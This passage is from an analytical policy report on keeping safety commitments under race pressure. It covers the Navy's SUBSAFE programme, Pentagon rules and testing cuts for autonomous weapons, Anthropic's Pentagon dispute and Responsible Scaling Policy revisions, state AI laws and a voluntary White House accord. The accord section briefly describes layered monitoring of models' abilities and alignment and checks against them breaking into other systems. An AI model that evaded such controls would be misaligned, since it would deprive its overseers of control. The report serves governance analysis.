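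Leveson argues that the programme's narrow scope also made it more acceptable and practical, because the extra rigour applied only to what a submarine needed to survive flooding. Shipyard managers could not complain that the rules covered everything on board.

The programme also limits the power of managers who have a schedule to meet. The official who certifies a new submarine also runs the building programme, so certification is not fully independent of production. But an engineering authority sets the standards, a separate safety office checks compliance, and either can stop the process until its objection is resolved. Managers may choose only from designs the engineering authority has approved. At Anthropic, by comparison, the chief executive and one designated officer can usually decide between them to go ahead with a model.

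Even so, a senior review group found in the mid-1980s that people inside SUBSAFE were treating specifications as goals rather than requirements, as the court of inquiry had found at Portsmouth. The group, which met after a number of equipment failures, blamed complacency after years of success. Until 1986, auditors had examined only individual submarines. From then on, they also audited every organisation involved, including headquarters, every two years. Fifty-five years after the sinking, Yurso told the U.S. Navy that pressure to build submarines faster and more cheaply was again tempting people to take shortcuts.

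### The warnings before 1963

These advantages were not enough to get the programme started. In November 1960, USS Barbel nearly sank when a pipe joint failed and flooded its engine room. Investigators found that somebody had used the wrong metal in the joint. The Navy could therefore treat the failure as a single mistake, and it did not act on the finding. In May 1961, a joint failed on Thresher itself. Rickover then required welded joints in the reactor systems, but by his account senior officers did not want tougher standards for the rest of the boat because of the expense.

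The Navy balked at a measure that would have added about 2 per cent to the price of a submarine, but two years later it accepted one that took every submarine in its fleet out of service in turn. The facts about the joints had hardly changed in that time, but 129 people had died. Yurso believes that if Thresher had survived its emergency, many of its faults would have gone uncorrected and SUBSAFE would not exist. The AI training pauses of summer 2026 also followed incidents, though far less serious ones.

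Rickover's rules made the Navy's response faster because, when Congress asked what a better system would look like, he could point to one already working in the reactor compartment of every nuclear submarine. Similarly, an AI developer that can't yet apply a strict standard to all its work could apply it to one part, so that it has a tested version ready when an accident or a longer lead makes it feasible to extend the standard to the rest.

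## Safety review of military AI

The United States and China are competing to put AI into weapons. Their armed forces have to decide how much testing a new system needs before troops rely on it, as the US Navy had to with its submarines. The United States made its main rule for such weapons in 2012, without waiting for other countries. Since 2025, the Pentagon has cut its testing staff and ordered faster adoption of AI, so recent events show which precautions last when a race speeds up.

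### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (revised January 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some of these weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces use them.

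| Kind of system | Example | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator chooses the targets | Homing missile | No |
| Supervised defence of bases, ships or crewed vehicles against sudden attack, aimed at equipment | Missile-defence battery guarding a base | No |
| Supervised defence of drones and other uncrewed vehicles, aimed at equipment | Automatic gun protecting a robot boat | No |
| Non-lethal force without physical impact, aimed at equipment | Radar jammer | No |
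| Other weapons that select and attack targets themselves | Drone that hunts for tanks by itself | Yes, twice |

Cyber weapons, mines and unarmed systems fall outside the directive altogether.

Weapons that skip the senior review still have to pass tests showing that they work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that they attack only within the time and area their commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must stop or ask an operator. After any later change to the software, testers have to check that the safety features still work. The directive applies eval gating to weapons. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver doesn't cover the tests.

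No treaty required the United States to review its military AI for safety. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the United States, China, Russia and several other countries have resisted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons in talks held since 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that the United States does not support a ban, and that officials have said it may be compelled to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

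The directive was easy to adopt alone because it bans nothing. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision clarified a vague process without imposing major new limits. The Harvard clinic objects that this could help the Pentagon develop autonomous weapons. It probably does, but officers also have a reason to follow a procedure that helps them get a good weapon approved.

### How often the Pentagon has used the review

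In 2019, seven years after the first version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. An official declined to tell Human Rights Watch (2023) and other groups whether that had changed. Later that year, the Pentagon again gave no examples of reviewed weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required annual reports on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029, and notice of every waiver. These go to congressional committees, so the public still doesn't know how many weapons have been reviewed.

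The low number doesn't prove that anyone evaded the rule, because few weapons select their own targets and the exemptions cover many of those that do. But the exemptions also cover some important uses of AI. A system that finds targets, ranks them and recommends a weapon doesn't need senior review if a person approves each strike, even if that person has only seconds to decide. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon in its own right.

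The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the 2023 version still applied in December. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the hurry and asked whether anyone had analysed how the changes might endanger American troops, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

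### Cuts to the testing office

The Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions, and under Directive 3000.09 it oversees the standards for testing autonomous weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from about 94 to 46. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) lists the remaining staff as 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The office also lost its authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

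To justify the cuts, Hegseth's memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He also expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). That is more than $6 million for each of the 48 jobs cut, far more than the salaries, so most of the saving must come from contractors and other spending.

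Even $300 million is less than 0.04 per cent of an annual defence budget of more than $800 billion. The Pentagon could easily have afforded to keep the staff, so speed was probably a more important reason for the cut than money. Duplicated paperwork can delay a weapon without making it safer, and Hegseth may have found some, but the size of the cut doesn't show how much of the lost work was duplication.

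Hegseth aimed the cuts at what he called "non-statutory" functions, which no law requires. Congress created the office by law, so he could shrink it but not close it. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill that Liang describes, which would write the directive's review process into law and give the testing office the added job of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected. The bill would also require a way to stop each weapon, records of how it chose its targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. It would forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version leaves far more to the Pentagon, and Congress had not passed the final bill by early December.

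### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), also known as the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memo that Hegseth issued on 9 January. He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so "speed wins", and told the Pentagon to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy has repeated this judgement in its own strategy.

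The memo gives no estimate of either risk and doesn't define alignment. It covers systems ranging from office assistants to swarms of drones. Its judgement is plausible for a program that drafts routine documents, since a person can correct the mistakes. It is much harder to defend for a weapon, where an error can kill someone before anyone notices it.

Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon to make the newest AI models available to its staff within 30 days of their public release. A ten-day set of tests would fit within this target if testers started promptly, and could finish even sooner if they had access to the model before its release. But the memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must remove. It also creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. On the face of it, that could include the senior review in Directive 3000.09,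 which is only Pentagon policy. The Senate bill would prevent the board from waiving that review.

The pressure for speed has continued. Hegseth announced in September that he wanted a new command for drones and other autonomous weapons, and a memo of 30 November scheduled it to begin operating on 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

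### Why commanders want reliable weapons

Commanders have their own reasons to want some testing, since automated weapons can fire on friendly forces. The American Patriot air-defence system uses radar to detect incoming missiles and aircraft, and can classify and fire on them with little human involvement. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar and shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between these accidents, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft.

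The Patriot's unreliability harmed the side that used it. Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen, and a coalition pilot attacked a Patriot battery that was protecting coalition forces. A commander who has seen this will want better identification of friendly aircraft, whether or not the enemy takes similar care. In the terms used for AI companies, the private gain from this precaution is large, so its net cost is low or negative.

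The failures were too rare for testing to measure easily. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was lower than that, testers would have needed about 60,000 flights without an accident. The failure rate was much higher as a share of engagements. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one engagement in five was against their own side.

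The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a thorough repair. It also found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust it. The Army had a good self-interested reason to fix the fault but did not do so in time. A Patriot battery guarding a base also seems to qualify for an exemption from the senior review, because operators supervise it and it defends against sudden attack, so the directive's testing rules matter more for such a weapon than its approval process.

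Measures that mainly protect civilians or the enemy have less support inside an armed force. Spending longer checking that a building is empty may save people who live nearby, but it mostly just delays the attacker. In 2025, the Pentagon moved to close offices it had set up a few years earlier to reduce harm to civilians. Senators who defend testing seem to understand this, because they mostly stress the danger to American troops. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), for example, said the cuts to the testing office would "cost service members' lives".

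Gallego also tried to show that protecting civilians serves the armed forces. If an American weapon kills allied soldiers or local civilians, the host country may close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy might trick a badly tested weapon into causing such an accident. This is a good argument for protecting civilians in operations that depend on an ally's permission, but it gives a commander much less reason to protect them in enemy territory.

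### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon under an agreement worth up to $200 million that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In his January strategy, Hegseth called for models without such restrictions and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" clauses in AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions.

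At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors as well as the Pentagon. Liang calls the government's actions "unprecedented".

Anthropic argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, that using it in them would put troops and civilians at risk, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can do. The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, that the law already set the limits, and that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Agreement was harder to reach because there is little consensus on what "autonomous" covers, a problem that *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses.

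The Pentagon was reasonably concerned that a supplier might withdraw a system in the middle of an operation, but it could have dealt with this by buying from another company. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the announcement. OpenAI said its contract permitted all lawful uses but ruled out mass domestic surveillance. It also said the contract cited the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 so that a later, weaker version would not loosen the terms.

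Losing the $200 million contract would by itself have delayed Anthropic by a little over two days under the simple rule, because that sum is about 0.9 per cent of the company's yearly spending on compute at the latest published rate. The supply-chain label was a more serious threat: if it had driven away customers who provided a tenth of the company's revenue, and Anthropic had cut its compute to match, the delay would have been about 28 days. Some private gains offset the damage. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the announcement, and the company was still able to sell shares to the public in November.

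Anthropic sued, and the first rulings were mixed. On 26 March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second supply-chain designation, made under a different law, while that case continued. At that stage, Anthropic could therefore work with other agencies but was still excluded from Pentagon contracts.

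The government then responded to the dispute with a general rule. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that NSPM-11 bars companies from disabling AI models that the government has deployed. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that the memorandum restricts changes to deployed systems and requires tests for security and reliability. Although the order was meant to speed up adoption, it kept tests that protect the user and removed a supplier's power to enforce its own limits.

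### China and human control

China has not published a review procedure like Directive 3000.09, so outsiders know little about how it approves AI weapons. In United Nations talks, Chinese diplomats have supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but they define these very narrowly. For example, the weapon would have to kill indiscriminately and be impossible to stop once started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict them.

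In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI and found that Chinese experts worry about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that soldiers could not trust. American testers have much the same concerns. The articles don't show whether China's armed forces delay a weapon when it fails a test.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

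Presidents Biden and Xi made an earlier, narrower but firmer promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

Bessent's version has no text, so it is unclear what it would forbid. Human involvement could mean that a person approves every target, or only that an officer decides where and when to release a drone that finds its own targets. American policy already allows the second. The Congressional Research Service explains that the "human judgment" in Directive 3000.09 does not require manual control of the weapon. Both countries could therefore make Bessent's promise without changing any weapons. A stricter promise would be hard to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look the same as one that doesn't. The target records that the Senate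 bill would require could show the difference, but only if each country let the other read them. Neither is likely to share records from weapons it may need to use against the other.

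## Writing a commitment that lasts

A developer that has chosen a safety measure still has to decide how firmly to commit to it. Any company in a race will sometimes want to drop a precaution because a rival seems to be catching up, so a commitment is useful only if it makes that harder. A commitment can take four main forms.

| Form | Example | How the developer can get out of it | When it fits |
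|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional promise | Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators | Openly breaking or rewriting the promise | The net cost is well below the developer's lead |
| Published goal | Anthropic's research projects on security | Missing the goal and explaining why | Nobody knows how long the work will take |
| Promise conditional on rivals | Anthropic's promise to delay a model while clearly ahead | Deciding that the condition doesn't hold | The developer could not bear the cost if rivals raced |
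| Support for a law that binds everyone | Amodei's proposals for federal legislation | Breaking the law, or persuading legislators to change it | The cost is larger than any one company's lead |

Anthropic has tried all four. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, is the best case to study because the company has rewritten it several times and keeps a public list of the changes.

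### What the early versions promised

The policy began as a set of if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it released version 3.0 in February. If a model gained a certain ability, such as helping someone create dangerous weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, and it would not train or deploy the model until they were adequate. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

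Anthropic's commitment worked well for ASL-3. The company developed its misuse classifiers partly because its own rules required them, and it activated the full set of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy.

The thresholds worked less well. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before it ended. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the ambiguous results persuaded few people. Its models were also approaching the blank levels,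 which might have required defences against the most capable states that RAND had said were not yet possible.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It could instead have set easy requirements for the levels it had left blank, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

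Anthropic also turned many of its own plans into published goals, listed in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade its progress openly. It also says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it is failing to reach it.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Gan's model gives this some support, since in it one company's restraint removes only about a quarter of the danger that a common rule would. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the old promise before learning the consequences of keeping it.

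In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to any self-regulation by AI companies. He was responding to Amodei's September essay, but his argument applies equally to the policy. He argues that companies do what makes money, and that regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down.

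Anthropic was right not to promise security that no company can yet build. But it also gave up its general promise to keep the risks from its own models acceptable, which a company can always keep by not training the next model. The old policy lasted through ASL-3, which Anthropic could meet while staying competitive, and ended before the levels that might have delayed it by months. That record supports Karpf's view that companies need outside rules more than it supports the hope that a company will keep a promise because it is firmly worded.

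### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced part of the old promise with three conditional ones. They are in an appendix that also appears in the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The first two rows of the table concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
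|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as needed, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
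| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The promise to delay while in the lead is sensible, because a leader can use its lead for safety work and still win. But Anthropic doesn't quantify "soon" or "significant". If it were 90 days ahead and considered 30 days a significant lead, it could delay for up to 60 days. If its threshold were 90 days, it would hardly delay at all. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close.

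One careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise in the second row. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors, and each has an 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards and being able to show that it does. If these chances are independent, there is only a 41 per cent chance that all four meet the condition.

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when race pressure is strongest. Since April, the policy has made clear that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and the company says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which is a statement of intent rather than a promise. It did pause some training in the summer, so it can be cautious without a binding clause.

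The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

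The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders learn from it that the company has lowered its standard and why. The clause is still risky if several companies adopt it. One company could relax its rules in response to a careless newcomer, and another could then cite the first company's weaker rules to relax its own. Standards could fall in several steps this way, even if every company except the newcomer remained more careful than at least one other.

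Conditional promises would be more reliable if someone outside the company decided whether the condition had been met. An evaluator with access to several companies could do this without revealing their secrets, by reporting only whether each has the safeguards in question.

### How a commitment fails while it remains on paper

A company can usually escape a commitment without cancelling it. The table lists five less obvious ways to do this, each with a sign that could alert an outsider.

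| Way of failing | What the company does | Sign that an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Redefined threshold | Changes what counts as dangerous | New wording appears shortly before a model would have crossed the old line |
| Waiver | Allows an exception to the rule | Exceptions recur, or have no end date |
| Missed deadline | Postpones the work | Dates differ between old and new copies of the plan |
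| Starved budget | Keeps the safety team but takes away its staff or chips | Safety's share of staff and compute falls, or the team publishes less |
| Compliance in form only | Follows the procedure without getting the protection | Every review ends in approval, or an outsider's test contradicts the company's records |

Anthropic's list of changes has several examples of redefinition. On 14 May 2025, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop, and it activated ASL-3 the same month. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question were more likely to come from jailbreaks. That may be true, but outsiders should take notice when a developer narrows a standard just before it takes effect.

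Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February. At first, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Under the July version, models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the actual pace of progress has doubled, or is about to, plausibly because of AI. The second condition would not be met if AI tools doubled the speed of research while other factors halved it, because the overall pace would stay the same. The company reasons that progress might well continue at that pace without accelerating. But the wording matters because crossing the threshold activates the two promises to delay. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

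A revision can also tighten a rule in one respect and loosen it in another. In February, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could significantly help a team cause far more damage than COVID-19. Since May, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must be able to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists. The best test of any revision is whether an existing model would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

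Waivers are easier to notice at Anthropic than at most companies. A comparison with rivals' safeguards in a risk report shows that the company has used rivals' risks to justify going ahead. Missed deadlines are visible too, because Anthropic keeps its old roadmaps online. They show, for example, that it moved the date for its isolated computing environment from May to September.

Budgets are harder to follow from outside. The staff cuts at the Pentagon's testing office were public because a government made them, but a company can move engineers or chips away from safety work without telling anyone. Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6 per cent of its research compute covers one week. Outsiders would need the same figure every quarter to tell whether the share is rising or falling.

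Compliance in form only is the hardest failure to detect, as with the Minuteman codes. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover "substantive outcomes". The company could therefore pass every year while its safeguards became weaker. An evaluator who can test the safeguards directly gives better protection, especially if the evaluator can also stop a release, as the Navy's independent certifiers can stop a submarine.

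Anthropic could make its policy last longer by changing the amendment process. At present, the board approves amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish a change on the day it takes effect. It could therefore loosen a threshold and rely on the new wording the same day. If it had to announce any loosening 60 days ahead, critics could respond before the change took effect, and the company would lose no time as long as it kept its existing commitments.

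### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September plan matches each step to the people able to carry it out. The first step, admitting embedded evaluators, needs only one company, and Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. The second, common safety standards and limits on speed, needs agreement among companies in democratic countries. The third needs democratic governments to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China's.

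The steps don't have to happen in this order, but the evaluators would make the other two easier to check. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have. He doesn't want companies to stop training. According to Karpf, both Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded favourably.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a pact to slow down research could look like such an agreement. AI companies have asked for an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and argues for safety talks with a different structure. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to release products could easily go on to discuss prices. If a government set the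 limit itself, competitors would not need a private agreement about speed.

For the third step, Amodei wants the United States to seek to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He welcomed the White House's decision to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline gives neither country an advantage in the race, so the two can agree on it more easily than on a limit on how fast they develop AI.

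In November, Amodei also outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. In June, he had already proposed a law on testing frontier models, which he said Anthropic would support with substantial funding. He presents the company's November measures as first steps towards following the broader law voluntarily.

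A developer can usefully combine an unconditional promise to follow a rule with support for legislation, because lawmakers can then see how the rule works at one company before they impose it on all of them. But rivals have some reason to be wary, because a law that holds every company to the same pace also tends to keep the leader ahead.

### How a law changes the calculation

Suppose a company is 90 days ahead of a rival and waits 60 days before using each new model in its research. In the earlier example, this delays it by 120 days over six models, so it ends up 30 days behind if the rival doesn't wait. If a law makes both companies wait, each is delayed by 120 days and the leader stays 90 days ahead.

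Gan's hurdle for adopting a safety measure falls from 8.3 points of hazard per month of delay in a race to 0.25 under a common rule, so a measure can be about 33 times less effective and still be worth adopting.

An American law does not bind Chinese developers, however. If the United States is seven months ahead and every American company loses 120 days, the national lead falls to about three months unless China slows down too. A second delay of the same length would eliminate that lead. A national law therefore makes measures that take weeks much easier to adopt, but delays of many months still depend on Amodei's third step.

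### What the state laws require

Congress has not passed such a law, but three states have passed narrower ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the laws' main requirements for large frontier developers.

| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
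| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

These laws mostly require disclosure and do not limit how fast a company may develop its models, but they still affect the race a little. A company that voluntarily reports its accidents looks worse than a rival that hides them, and this disadvantage shrinks when both must report.

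The fines are too small to deter a leading company by themselves. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic spends about that much on compute in less than half an hour. Bad publicity and lawsuits are more likely to deter one. New York's rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they cover the leading companies but not small ones.

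SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Developers then have fewer ways to drop a commitment quietly, but they also have a reason to promise less. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, so a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically become enforceable. Illinois's audits could help expose developers that comply in form only, if the auditors test safeguards as well as read records.

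Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, the states have a political opportunity and a moral duty to protect their citizens. State laws are a good start on disclosure. A limit on the speed of AI development would be harder for one state to justify, because it would delay that state's companies but might not delay developers elsewhere.

### The White House Accord

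The federal government has so far chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control:

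1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

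The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of this requires them to slow down.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that no public authority has the power to receive the reports or punish a company that breaks its word. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the companies may decide how much oversight to have. A company could therefore comply by hiring an outside auditor and giving it a narrow question.

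Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text is consistent with Amodei's view, since it mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

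Even without penalties, the accord makes it easier for a company to adopt outside audits, because its main American rivals have promised to do the same. It helps much less if a company wants to delay a model, because no signatory has promised to wait too. Outsiders can judge how seriously each company takes the accord by whether it names its auditor, publishes what it asked the auditor to examine, and reports any failures the auditor found.
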